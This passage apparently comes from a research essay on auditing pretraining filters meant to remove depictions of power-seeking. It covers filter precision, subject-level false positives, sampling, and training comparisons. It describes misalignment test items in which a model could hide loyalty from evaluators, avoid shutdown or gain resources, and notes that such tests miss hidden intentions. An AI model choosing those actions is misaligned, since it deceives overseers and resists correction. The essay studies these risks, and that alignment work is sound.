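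A developer who measures precision on a test set can easily miss this problem, because test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of targets than the corpus does. If a third of the test documents were targets, the same filter would have a precision of 96 percent. Targets made up 36 percent of the test set O'Brien and colleagues used for their biology filter.

Test sets can also make a filter look worse than it is. The precision and recall that O'Brien and colleagues report imply that their blocklist flagged about 69 percent of the non-targets in the larger version of their test, but it flagged only 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. The test was much harder because it contained many biology papers and because a third of its non-targets were web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. Neither the precision nor the false positive rate from such a test applies to the whole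 corpus.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used a random sample instead. Like Rathi and Radford, they tried to keep language models from learning medicine. They had a large model label 50,000 random pages from a corpus of educational web text, then trained a small classifier on some of these pages and tested it on others. At a strict threshold, 94 percent of the pages the classifier flagged were medical, but it found only 51 percent of the medical pages. At a loose threshold, it found 99 percent of the medical pages, but only 45 percent of the pages it flagged were medical.

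They used the loose threshold to choose which pages to remove from the corpus, because a model can learn some medicine from even a few remaining medical pages. They used the strict one to select pages for an additional procedure that trained the model to predict medical text badly. Precision mattered more there because an ordinary page selected by mistake would have damaged the model's general abilities.

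These figures depend on medicine being common in that corpus. The strict threshold selected 5 percent of the text and the loose one 20 percent, which implies that roughly 9 percent of the corpus was medical. The false positive rates were therefore about 0.3 percent and 12 percent. If the classifier kept those rates in a corpus where targets made up only 0.5 percent of the text, its precision would fall to about 44 percent at the strict threshold and 4 percent at the loose one. A power-seeking filter would need to be considerably better than this medical classifier for most of what it removed to be targets, even if it missed half of them.

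### How an average hides the damage

Suppose that 15 million of the non-target documents in the example are about history, and that the filter wrongly removes 15 percent of them. This costs the corpus 2.25 million history documents, but the overall false positive rate can still be 2 percent. Here is one set of invented rates that gives this result:

| Subject | Non-target documents | False positive rate | Removed by mistake |
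|---|---|---|---|
| History | 15 million | 15% | 2.25 million |
| Fiction and film | 20 million | 12% | 2.4 million |
| Politics and law | 25 million | 10% | 2.5 million |
| Business and economics | 60 million | 3% | 1.8 million |
| Everything else | 377.5 million | 0.26% | 1 million |
| Total | 497.5 million | 2% | 9.95 million |

The overall rate is an average weighted by the number of documents in each subject, so recipes and product pages dominate it. The first four subjects contain 24 percent of the ordinary documents and 90 percent of the mistakes. The average would also be 2 percent if the filter removed two thirds of the history documents and made no other mistakes.

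*TraceGuard* (2026) reports a case of the same effect in a different kind of data. Its filter looks for maliciously altered examples in collections of captioned images. On a clean collection, where every removal was a mistake, the filter removed 5 percent of the examples overall but 43 percent of those that ranked unusually high on at least three of the features it uses to detect tampering. A gap is unsurprising, since the filter bases its decisions on those features, and the pattern did not hold in all the data. Still, the overall rate alone would not have shown how high the rate was for some examples.

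Developers should therefore report separate false positive rates for each subject, each source (such as news sites or digitized books) and each format (such as a timeline or a biography). A timeline of the Roman Empire and a biography of Nero have the same subject, but the biography is much more likely to resemble a target. In the Dolma study by Johnson and colleagues, format explained more of the variation in narrative scores than either subject or source. Reporting every combination would be impractical, because 20 subjects, 10 formats and 5 sources make 1,000 combinations. Developers can start with the three separate breakdowns, then look at combinations where the rates are high.

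*CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a filtered web corpus, offers a good model for presenting the results. It shows the mix of subjects before filtering, after filtering and among the removed documents, along with the relative change in each subject's share. The relative change is important because a large loss in a small subject would barely show on a chart of the whole corpus. In the example above, history falls from 3.0 to 2.6 percent of the ordinary documents, a relative loss of 13 percent.

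A preset list of subjects can still miss a category nobody thought of. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) avoids the need for a list by comparing how many removed and kept documents contain each word or pair of words, adjusting for how common the term is generally. It does this within each source, because otherwise the comparison might just show which sources the filter removes most. The researchers then calculate how much more often the filter removes documents with a given trait than other documents from the same source. In one collection of exercises, the filter removed requests to write a Python function at 1.74 times the usual rate, and problems that involved modeling with calculus at about half the usual rate.

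Applying this method to a power-seeking filter might show that the filter removes documents containing "regent", "shareholder" or "checkmate" unusually often. Someone would then have to read a sample of those documents to find out whether the filter was meant to remove them.

### What audits of earlier filters found

Researchers have audited several filters meant to remove obscene, hateful or badly written text. These audits are now partly of historical interest, but they show what kinds of damage to look for.

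*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a corpus made from a 2019 snapshot of the web. C4's creators had removed every page that contained any word from a list of obscenities, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics.

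They also used a statistical model to estimate each page's variety of English. The word list removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified many web pages, but the gap is large.

Across all varieties, the list removed about 8 percent of pages. Based on the published percentages, only about 440,000 of the original 395 million pages were in African American English, so the overall rate would have stayed at about 8 percent whether the list removed all of them or none.

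The C4 figures also show why developers should count tokens as well as documents. The list removed 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the tokens, because the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the kept ones about 430. A long page is more likely to contain a forbidden word. Similarly, a power-seeking filter that removed a whole document because of one passage would be more likely to remove long books.

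A filter can also remove many pages on a subject its designers didn't have in mind. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their creators. They used these descriptions to sort the sites by topic, occupation and location, then ran ten common filters on another page from each site. The filters were meant to select well-written or English text. One set of rules, from DeepMind's Gopher model, checks features such as word length, repetition and the presence of common words like "the" and "with". It removed 47 percent of pages from fashion sites but 19 percent from legal sites. Among individual creators, it removed 42 percent of jewelry designers' pages and 16 percent of counselors'.

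The Gopher rules filtered out many fashion pages, though nobody designed them to. Lucy and colleagues looked at pages from heavily filtered topics and found many lists of product names and specifications, from pages that had probably been mostly pictures. Many of these pages may therefore have been poor training text, but removing them still changed what a model could learn about fashion.

Other filters in the study scored pages by their similarity to a chosen collection of good writing. Filters trained to recognize pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news sites, while one trained on Wikipedia articles gave high scores to pages about research and film. When set to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, one of these filters removed a third of the pages by home inspectors. A classifier for power-seeking text could be biased by its training examples in a similar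 way. If its harmless examples came mostly from encyclopedias, it might keep an encyclopedic account of an event but remove a memoir's account of it.

Lucy and colleagues also kept the audit independent of the filters by taking each site's topic from its description of itself, while the filters scored a different page. An auditor of a power-seeking filter could similarly use library catalog headings for books and section names for newspaper articles. If the auditor instead sorted documents with a classifier similar to the filter, both might make the same mistakes. For example, if both misclassified a biography of a queen as a thriller, the audit would not count its removal as a loss of historical text.

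Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied who disappears from a corpus when developers filter out harmful text. They searched five samples of web pages for names of people and looked up each person's gender and origin in public databases. They then applied seven filters. Here are the shares of mentions that four of them removed:

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
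|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, while the two quality filters did the opposite. The quality filters were also poor at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia-based one kept at least 90 percent of the sentences that the other filters flagged as harmful.

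Two filters with the same purpose can also remove quite different text. Profanity-check flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that another toxicity classifier, based on FastText, flagged. Another filter in the study used a word list meant to catch hate speech, and one of its most frequent matches was "slave". It presumably removed some histories of slavery, and a filter for depictions of power-seeking could easily do the same.

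The results for women don't prove that the filters made mistakes, because some of the removed sentences may have been what the developers wanted to remove. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, although this wasn't one of the most common in the original sample. The C4 and AboutMe studies have the same limitation, because they mostly measured how much text the filters removed from each group. Finding out how much of that text was removed by mistake requires reading the documents.

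### Sampling the removed documents

To estimate precision, an auditor draws a random sample of removed documents and has people label them. The number of documents needed is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the precision the auditor expects, e is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the value that gives 95 percent confidence. If the expected precision is 19 percent and the margin is 2 percentage points, the auditor needs about 1,500 documents. An auditor who doesn't know what precision to expect can set p to 0.5, which gives the largest sample, about 2,400. These numbers are the same whether the filter removed one million documents or one billion.

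The same sample provides a good estimate of the false positive rate, because the developer already knows how many documents the filter removed. In the example, the 1,500 labels would show that 81 percent of the 12.325 million removed documents were ordinary, give or take 2 points. That is 9.95 million of the 497.5 million ordinary documents, a false positive rate of 2 percent, give or take 0.05 points. An auditor who sampled ordinary documents at random and counted how many the filter had removed would need about 300,000 of them to be equally precise.

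This makes it practical to report false positives by subject. If the filter removes 2.55 million history documents, and labelers find that 88 percent of a sample of 400 weren't targets, then the filter removed an estimated 2.25 million documents by mistake. That is 15 percent of the 15 million ordinary history documents, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Covering 20 subjects this way would take 8,000 labels.

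Some false positives also do more harm than others, but a count weights them equally. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters and chatbot safety classifiers, annotators considered both the harm of keeping a sentence and the harm of removing it. Only one of the four pretraining filters flagged a sentence of practical health advice, which an annotator wanted to keep because people with the condition would otherwise lose useful information. An annotator objected to another removal because it would lose some political points of view. Labelers of a power-seeking filter could record whether a wrongly removed document contains material found on thousands of other pages, such as a summary of *Macbeth*, or rare material, such as an account of a little-known coup.

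### Looking for missed targets

Estimating recall is harder because missed targets are rare. In the example, only about 1 in 3,900 kept documents is a target. A random sample of 1,000 kept documents would probably contain none, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the filter had found everything.

A better method is to divide the kept documents into bands by the classifier's score, then sample most heavily just below the threshold, where missed targets should be most common. They might be distributed like this:

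| Score | Kept documents | Missed targets | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 5 million | 100,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Middle | 45 million | 20,000 | 1 in 2,250 |
| Lowest | 437.7 million | 5,000 | 1 in 87,500 |

The auditor multiplies the number of documents in each band by the share of targets in that band's sample, then adds the results. A sample of 2,000 from the top band would contain about 40 missed targets, enough for a reasonable estimate.

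The lowest band remains a problem because it is so large. If a sample of n documents contains no targets, the true share could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95 percent confidence. An auditor who reads 3,000 documents from the lowest band and finds no targets can rule out only a share above 0.1 percent. But 0.1 percent of this band is almost 438,000 documents, enough to reduce recall from 95 to 81 percent. To rule out more than 25,000 missed targets, the auditor would need to label about 52,500 documents from the band and find no targets.

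The lowest band would also contain any depictions of power-seeking that the classifier misses. A dry account of how a minister outlasted three presidents might get a very low score because it never mentions soldiers or conspiracies. One way to find such cases is to run a second filter that works differently and read the documents that only it flags. The two toxicity classifiers in Stranisci and Hardmeier's study had little overlap in what they flagged, which suggests that a second filter could flag many documents the first did not, though some of these would be its own mistakes.

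Developers could also have a large language model read the 52,500 documents, but even a fairly accurate model would produce mostly false alarms. If it wrongly labeled 1 percent of ordinary documents as targets, it would report about 525 missed targets when there was probably at most one. People would then have to check every document it flagged. Human labelers who made mistakes that often would produce as many false alarms.

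### Where the labels come from

An audit needs labels that the developer didn't use to build the filter. Glarou and Jaggi divided their labeled pages into three sets, one to train the classifier, one to choose a threshold, and one for the final test.

Even when no document appears in both the training and test sets, a classifier can do well on the test by recognizing another version of a document it was trained on. To prevent this, O'Brien and colleagues put each scientific paper and its rewritten versions in the same set. Famous stories would cause the same problem for a power-seeking filter, so a developer should put *Macbeth*, its plot summaries and its modern retellings in one set.

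The labelers shouldn't know which documents the filter removed, because this could influence their judgment. The auditor can mix removed and kept documents and hide the scores. At least two people should label each document independently, and the report should include Krippendorff's alpha and a range for precision. Suppose two people read the 1,500 removed documents. They both call 240 targets, and in another 105 cases only one of them does. Precision is then 16 percent if both must agree and 23 percent if one is enough. For power-seeking, this disagreement could easily matter more than the 2-point sampling error.

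Labels from a model need checking too. Glarou and Jaggi compared their labeling model with 300 pages they had labeled by hand, and it reached a respectable F1 of 0.89. If the 300 pages were a random sample, only about 27 were medical, so the figure is rough. When a classifier is trained and tested on labels from the same model, the test also can't detect mistakes that the two share. For example, if the model labeled every monarch a usurper, a classifier that learned to do the same would still score well.

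### Applying this to the blocklist for AI text

Tice and colleagues designed their blocklist to catch every target document in their own labeled set, but they did not report its precision. The share of their 299 non-target documents that the list flagged would have given some idea of how often it flags documents wrongly, but not a reliable false positive rate, because the set wasn't a random sample.

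We can still work out roughly what the precision must have been. For any filter:

precision = recall × share of targets ÷ share of text removed

The blocklist flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data. Its targets were depictions of misaligned AIs and other non-human beings in conflict with people. Even with perfect recall, its precision would be about 5 percent if targets made up 0.5 percent of the data, and 11 percent if they made up 1 percent. For at least half of the flagged text to be targets, they would have to make up more than 4.6 percent of an ordinary web corpus, which is very hard to believe.

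This standard may be slightly unfair, because Tice and colleagues also meant to remove most general discussion of AI. If every page about machine learning counts as a target, precision is higher. Auditors have to specify which definition they use, and for this blocklist it would make sense to report precision under both.

One of the filter's most frequent triggers was the pair "MI" and "risk". "MI" presumably stood for machine intelligence, but doctors use it for myocardial infarction, or heart attack, and it is also the postal abbreviation for Michigan. Articles about heart attacks often mention risk, so the filter may have removed many cardiology articles. An audit by subject, or reading a few hundred flagged documents, would probably have revealed this.

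Looking for missed targets would require a slightly different method, because a blocklist doesn't produce a score. An auditor could start with documents that contain a word for an intelligent entity but none of the negative words, which might include a story in which a robot quietly copies itself to another computer. The auditor could then check documents that contain a negative word but no listed entity, such as a story about a murderous machine known only by its name. This second group would be far larger, and most of its documents would have nothing to do with machines.

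None of this undermines the experiment's finding about AI text, since a filter with low precision can still remove nearly all its targets. But it makes the cause of the filtered model's behavior less certain, because the filter also removed a large amount of ordinary text, and losing some of that text might have affected the behavior.

### Matched pairs

Sampling can show that a filter removes too much history, but not why. The classifier might be reacting to military words, to a narrative style or to the conduct it is supposed to detect. To tell these apart, a developer can write two versions of a passage that differ in only one respect and compare the classifier's scores.

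| What changes | First version | Second version | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's job | The general planned all winter, moved the strongest to the south side and held the rest back until April. | The same sentence about a gardener. | Keep both |
| Narration or analysis | The colonel told the president that the soldiers outside were there to protect him, then seized the radio station. | Plotters often seize a radio station early, and may tell the president that the soldiers outside are there to protect him. | Remove the first, keep the second |
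| Permission | With the board's approval, the treasurer moved the reserves to an account that only she could open. | Without telling the board, the treasurer moved the reserves to an account that only she could open. | Keep the first, remove the second |
| The country | The colonel's coup, set in Portugal. | The same coup, set in Peru. | Remove both |
| The style | The colonel's coup in flat, factual prose. | The same coup with words like "treacherous" and "bloodthirsty". | Remove both |

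The general and the gardener are both doing their jobs, so the filter should treat the two sentences alike. If it removes only the sentence about the general, it is reacting to the word "general" or to what the rest of the sentence suggests when a general is the subject. The coup examples test for the opposite mistake, which is treating different texts alike. If the filter removes both the story and the analysis, it has probably learned to recognize coups as a topic, and it will remove much political science writing.

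The pair about the treasurer is the hardest, because the two versions differ only in whether the board knows and approves. A classifier can pass the pair about the general by ignoring job titles, but to pass this one, it has to detect whether someone has exceeded their authority. The pair about the two countries tests whether the classifier has picked up national bias from the labelers.

One pair is weak evidence, so a developer needs a few hundred of each kind. Suppose that in 200 pairs about generals and gardeners, the filter removes only the general's version 46 times and only the gardener's version 4 times, and treats both the same in the other 150. If the job made no difference, the 50 unequal decisions should split about evenly, and a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than one time in a billion. The developer should also compare the average scores, because a word can raise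 a score a lot without pushing it past the threshold, and the filter would then make more mistakes if the threshold were lowered.

The versions should come from real documents of a few hundred words, with as few edits as possible. Anthropic's experience with its weapons filter suggests that classifiers can do well on artificial text but worse on real pages. Some edits also make a passage implausible. If a gardener seizes a radio station, the classifier may react to the strangeness of the passage, so the plan has to be plausible for both people.

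Matched pairs can't replace sampling, because they don't show how often a problem occurs in the corpus. A filter might fail every test about gardeners and still wrongly remove very little text. But the pairs can help the developer decide what to fix. If the filter reacts to military titles, the developer can add training examples in which generals do ordinary things, such as inspecting kitchens or writing about their childhoods. The developer then needs new pairs to test the new version, because the old ones are no longer an independent test once they have been used to improve the filter.

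## Testing the filter by training models on what is left

An audit of the removed documents can't show what a model fails to learn because of the filter. If a filter wrongly removes 15 percent of the history documents in a corpus, the other 85 percent may cover the same events, and a model trained on the remaining text may answer history questions as well as one trained on the full corpus.

An audit also counts only the filter's mistakes, but a model can learn useful things from the documents the filter correctly removes. A model learns how coups happen from accounts of coups, and the story of Linda and David gives it practice at working out what one person is hiding from another. Even a filter with perfect precision could therefore make a model worse at history or at reading intentions. A developer has to train models and compare them to find out whether this happens, and whether the filter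 improves behavior at all.

### Two models, with and without AI text

Tice and colleagues tested their AI-only blocklist by training two models of 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), one on ordinary text and the other on filtered text. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more in midtraining, the final stage of pretraining.

Midtraining used 25 billion tokens of long web documents, 24 billion from a curated collection called ClimbMix, and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions with answers, which familiarized the models with the format of the later tests. The researchers also raised the amount of text the models could take in at once from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

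For the filtered model, they replaced the flagged documents in both pretraining and midtraining with repeats of randomly chosen unflagged ones. For the unfiltered model, they took a model that O'Brien and colleagues had already pretrained with the same settings and ran only the midtraining themselves.

To measure the misalignment rate, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the model's own values while hiding this from evaluators. The misaligned action usually has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Claude based 2,671 of the questions on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 on a textbook.

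The researchers told the model that it was an AI, then asked every question in eight versions, combining four wordings with both orders of the two actions. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that choose the misaligned action, so a model that guessed at random would score about 50 percent. On the article questions, the unfiltered model scored 45 percent and the filtered model scored 31 percent. On the textbook questions, they scored 40 and 22 percent.

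Both models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of 2.15 million example conversations followed by pairs of better and worse replies. The gap narrowed but didn't close:

| Misalignment rate (%) | Articles, unfiltered | Articles, filtered | Textbook, unfiltered | Textbook, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 44.7 | 30.9 | 39.6 | 21.7 |
| After, with no role given | 34.9 | 30.8 | 29.2 | 24.6 |
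| After, as "an AI assistant" | 41.0 | 31.4 | 38.8 | 25.7 |
| After, as "a helpful AI assistant" | 40.3 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 27.0 |
| After, as a helpful, honest and harmless one | 33.5 | 27.7 | 31.3 | 23.1 |

After post-training, the filter's advantage shrank from 14 points to between 4 and 10 on the article questions, and from 18 to between 5 and 13 on the textbook questions. Post-training improved the unfiltered model in every case but made the filtered one slightly worse on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues suspect that the safety examples were a poor match for the test, because they dealt mostly with users' harmful requests and hardly at all with AIs that deceive or seek power.

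OLMo 3 7B, an open model of about the same size, had rates of 14 and 10 percent when told it was an AI assistant. Its developers used different text and more post-training, so the comparison is rough, but they evidently reached lower rates without this filter.

### How to read the misalignment rates

The questions are easy for a capable model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The test therefore measures which character a model plays by default. A capable model with hidden bad intentions would pass it.

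The unfiltered model was also the most inclined to choose an answer by its position, which pushes its score toward 50 percent because each question appears in both orders. For most wordings, though, the models chose the first action between 40 and 60 percent of the time. If the unfiltered model reached 60 percent by picking the first action on one question in five regardless of content, its misalignment rate on the remaining article questions would be about 43 percent. Position therefore probably explains only a point or two of the gap.

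The results were less favorable on a personality test about how the model would respond in everyday situations, such as a user wanting to destroy someone's business in revenge. Before post-training, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think it answered more randomly because it had learned little about how an AI should behave. Post-training removed most of the differences. Still, a power-seeking filter ought to reduce traits like Machiavellianism.

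Answers to two-way questions also don't necessarily predict what a model does in longer tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same questions on a model about the size of o4-mini, after training it on stories of either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The two kinds of story led to different answers, but made no consistent difference in realistic chats or when the model worked as an agent. OpenAI added text rather than removing it, so its result doesn't refute the one for filtering, but it suggests that a test of filtering should include realistic chats and agent tasks.

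Chance could also explain some of the difference, because Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition. Their published errors of about 1 or 2 points measure how much the rates vary between the eight versions of a question. Two models trained on the same text from different random starting points could differ by more. Tice and colleagues cite research suggesting that training is fairly stable across starting points, and a gap of 14 or 18 points is large, but nobody has measured this variation for this test.

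The experiment also can't show which of the removed documents mattered, because it didn't include a comparison model trained with the same amount of other text removed.

### What happened to the models' abilities

After post-training, Tice and colleagues gave both models seven standard tests:

| Test | What it measures | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 school and professional subjects | 0.53 | 0.53 |
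| ARC Easy | Elementary science | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| PIQA | Common sense about physical objects | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| CUTE | Spelling and the characters in words | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Average | | 0.49 | 0.48 |

CUTE accounts for about half of the small drop in the average. Text about rogue AIs probably doesn't help a model learn to spell, so this may well be chance. Across all the models in the project, most of which differed only in their text about AI, scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.69 on PIQA and from 0.24 to 0.38 on GSM8K. A five-point difference on a single test is therefore weak evidence that filtering had an effect.

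None of these figures isolates planning, strategy, history or economics. GSM8K problems take several steps but involve no opponent. MMLU includes history and economics among dozens of other subjects. Its three high-school history subjects supply about 600 of roughly 14,000 questions, so if filtering had lowered accuracy on them by 10 points, the overall score would have fallen by only about half a point. Rounding to two decimals could hide that drop. The results are good evidence that the AI-only filter did no broad damage, but they would look much the same if it had seriously harmed performance in one of these subjects.

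### A three-way comparison

A newer experiment filtered harmful text in general, not only text about AI. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. A classifier scored every document for harmfulness from 0 to 5, and one model learned nothing from documents that scored 3 or more, which made up 5.5 percent of the text. This model didn't make the gains on unfamiliar moral dilemmas that the researchers got by adding first-person comments to documents throughout pretraining.

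This is weak evidence about a power-seeking filter, because harmfulness is a different criterion. A calm account of how Bismarck edited the Ems telegram would probably get a low harmfulness score, and a string of insults that involves no plan might get a high one.

The missing experiment would compare three models that differ only in what they learn from:

- The unfiltered model learns from the whole corpus.
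- The filtered model learns from everything except depictions of power-seeking by any agent, human or machine.
- The randomly reduced model loses the same amount of text as the filtered one, chosen at random from the same subjects and formats. If the filter removes 400 million tokens of political biography, this model loses 400 million tokens of random political biography.

Minder and colleagues used a good method for keeping everything else equal. They gave the filtered model the same documents in the same order as the unfiltered one, but masked the harmful documents so that the model was not adjusted on them. A developer could mask the chosen documents in the same way for both the filtered model and the randomly reduced one. This would avoid replacement text, which changes the mix of subjects. Both models would learn from the same amount of text, slightly less than the unfiltered model.

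The randomly reduced model makes the results much easier to interpret, as these invented outcomes illustrate:

| Measure | Unfiltered | Filtered | Randomly reduced | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment rate | 40% | 28% | 39% | Removing depictions of power-seeking improved behavior. |
| Misalignment rate | 40% | 28% | 29% | Losing any text on these subjects has the same effect. |
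| History score | 53% | 52% | 53% | The remaining text covers nearly everything the test asks. |
| History score | 53% | 45% | 46% | The filter removes too much history, and a more precise one would help. |
| History score | 53% | 45% | 52% | The depictions themselves taught the history. |

The last outcome would be the worst for the proposal because a more precise filter couldn't fix it. The damage would come from losing documents that the filter had correctly removed.

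### Choosing the tests

A test is useful only if the unfiltered model's score has room to fall and is well below perfect. The strongest models of 2026 may have nearly perfect scores on older tests such as MMLU, but a model that scores 53 percent is not close to that limit.

Small models are more likely to score near chance even without filtering. Rathi and Radford found that their models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters had learned too little medicine for multiple-choice questions to reveal whether a filter had worked. O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this by training their unfiltered model until it answered half of a set of biology questions correctly. Glarou and Jaggi instead measured the probability a model assigned to the text of the correct answer, which can reveal a loss of knowledge even when the model's choices look like guesses.

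These existing tests would be a reasonable starting point:

| Ability | Test | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | PlanBench | Find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks |
| Strategic games | GTBench | Play games such as Nim and simplified poker |
| History | MMLU's history subjects | Answer exam questions, many with a source passage |
| History | HiST-LLM | Judge whether past societies had features such as full-time officials |
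| Economics | MMLU's economics subjects | Answer questions on prices, trade and employment |
| Reading intentions | Social IQa | Explain why someone acted or what they will want next |
| Reading intentions | FANToM | Keep track of who knows what as people join and leave a conversation |

These tests date from 2019 to 2024, so a developer should first run the unfiltered model on each and drop any on which it scores near chance or near perfect. A company testing a frontier model would probably have to drop several.

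Two kinds of measurement avoid the ceiling. In a game between the filtered and the unfiltered model, a win rate of 50 percent means the filter did no harm, however strong the players are. A developer can also measure how well each model predicts new text, such as history books published after the corpus was collected. The filtered model should be worse than the unfiltered one at predicting accounts of coups. If it is also worse at predicting accounts of lawful elections, the filter has weakened the model on material it was meant to spare.

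Some of the existing tests may also be too remote from the removed text. A model that has never read about a conspiracy can probably still solve block-stacking problems, but it may be bad at deciding which committee members to approach first. Developers would need to write planning problems that involve other people with plans of their own. A good reader can answer some of MMLU's history questions from the source passages alone, so new history questions should require knowledge of the events. One set could cover events that the filter removes, such as Bismarck's unauthorized taxes, and another could cover events that it should keep, such as his health insurance law.

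Two-way questions alone are not enough to test behavior. A filter that covers human agents should be tested with the model playing a treasurer or a minister as well as an AI assistant. The text adventures in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark would be especially useful, because a model that seeks less power only because it plays badly would also earn fewer points.

The tests also have to be large. With 600 history questions and scores near 53 percent, the difference between two models has a margin of error of almost 6 points. A margin of 2 points requires about 4,800 questions. Comparing the two models' answers question by question reduces that number somewhat, because the models tend to get the same questions wrong.

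### What would count as success

Developers should set the standard before training, because they could easily find an encouraging number among dozens of results. One reasonable standard would require the filtered model's misalignment rate after post-training to be at least 5 points lower than either of the other models', and its score in each of the five areas to be no more than 2 points below the unfiltered model's. The filter would then fail if the history score fell by 6 points and the other four scores stayed the same, even though the average would fall by only 1.2 points.

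To pass, the results have to rule out a loss of more than 2 points, with a margin of error that includes chance variation between training runs. Finding no significant loss wouldn't be enough, because a small experiment can easily miss one. If runs on the same text have a standard deviation of 1 point, three runs of each model give a margin of about 2.3 points, and four runs give about 1.7. Training three models four times each would cost around $420,000, at the $35,000 per run that Tice and colleagues spent. A company that trains frontier models could easily afford that, though it is a lot for a university group.

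A mixed result would still be useful. If the misalignment rate fell by 10 points and the history score by 4, a developer might accept that tradeoff for a model that manages a power grid but reject it for one that tutors students.

### Whether the damage shrinks in larger models

Trials with small models are much cheaper, but they may mislead if the effects of filtering change with size. Glarou and Jaggi provide the most direct evidence on this. They removed 20 percent of a corpus to keep models from learning medicine, and trained models of four sizes on the rest. The table shows how much worse each model became at predicting correct answers than an unfiltered model of the same size. The figures are increases in loss, so higher is worse:

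| Parameters | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |

Filtering damaged biology, which the researchers wanted to keep, roughly a quarter to a third as much as medicine at every model size, while general subjects barely changed. There is no sign that larger models made up for the missing text. A filter for power-seeking could do lasting damage to history if history is related to power-seeking as biology is to medicine, and a general average would again not show it.

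Rathi and Radford had better results by filtering individual tokens. In their largest models, biology scores dropped slightly and other subjects showed no noticeable loss. They also found that larger models can relearn much of a kept subject from the remaining text. Part of the damage to biology may therefore come from removing whole documents, which is a reason to include a power-seeking filter that masks only the relevant sentences.

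Other work suggests that larger models might lose more from filtering. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a raw sample of the web and on five versions of it cleaned with standard quality filters. Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the cleaned versions than on the raw text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best with the raw text if they trained for long enough. Larger models even benefited from additional documents whose words were in random order.

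The quality filters discarded between half and 98 percent of the text, far more than a power-seeking filter would, so this is only indirect evidence. Mohri and colleagues also project that, on their whole 240-trillion-token web collection, the advantage of raw text would appear only with about 2,000 times the computation they estimate for the largest existing training runs. Still, the finding suggests that a large model can learn from text that is useless to a small one. If so, a trial on a small model would underestimate how much removing that text would harm a large model.

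The effect of selecting training text can reverse as models get larger. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), training on web text selected for its educational value seemed to help models with 240 million parameters judge whether one sentence follows from another. At 1 billion parameters, it lowered accuracy by 4.4 points compared with a less selective corpus. The paper recommends checking decisions about training text at several model sizes before a full run.

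The benefits of filtering could also depend on model size. Minder and colleagues found that adding their comments from the start of pretraining reduced risky choices more than adding them only near the end, by about 4 points in a smaller model and 19 points in a larger one trained on five times as much text. Similarly, a filter might have no measurable effect at 1 billion parameters but work at 7 billion. Or it might fail in a very capable model, if the model can learn from the few examples the filter misses.

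A developer should therefore run the three-way comparison at three or more model sizes and measure each ability separately. If the drop in history scores grew from 1 point at 1 billion parameters to 2 at 3 billion and 4 at 7 billion, the filter would be a bad choice for a frontier model, even though the smallest trial had met the standard.

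## What a filtered model can still learn about seeking power

A model could still become power-seeking even if a filter removed every target document. It could work out the advantages of power from the remaining text. Later training could reward it for gaining control, or a small set of bad examples could make it malicious.

### Working it out from ordinary text

The definition of a target document deliberately excludes explanations, lawful conduct and stories of survival, so these stay in the training text. A model would still learn from them that firms hold cash for bad years, that chess players avoid losing pieces early, and that a climber who runs out of oxygen doesn't reach the summit. It would learn from economics textbooks that a seller without competitors can charge more. From such examples, it could conclude that resources and survival help with most goals, even without reading stories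 about scheming machines.

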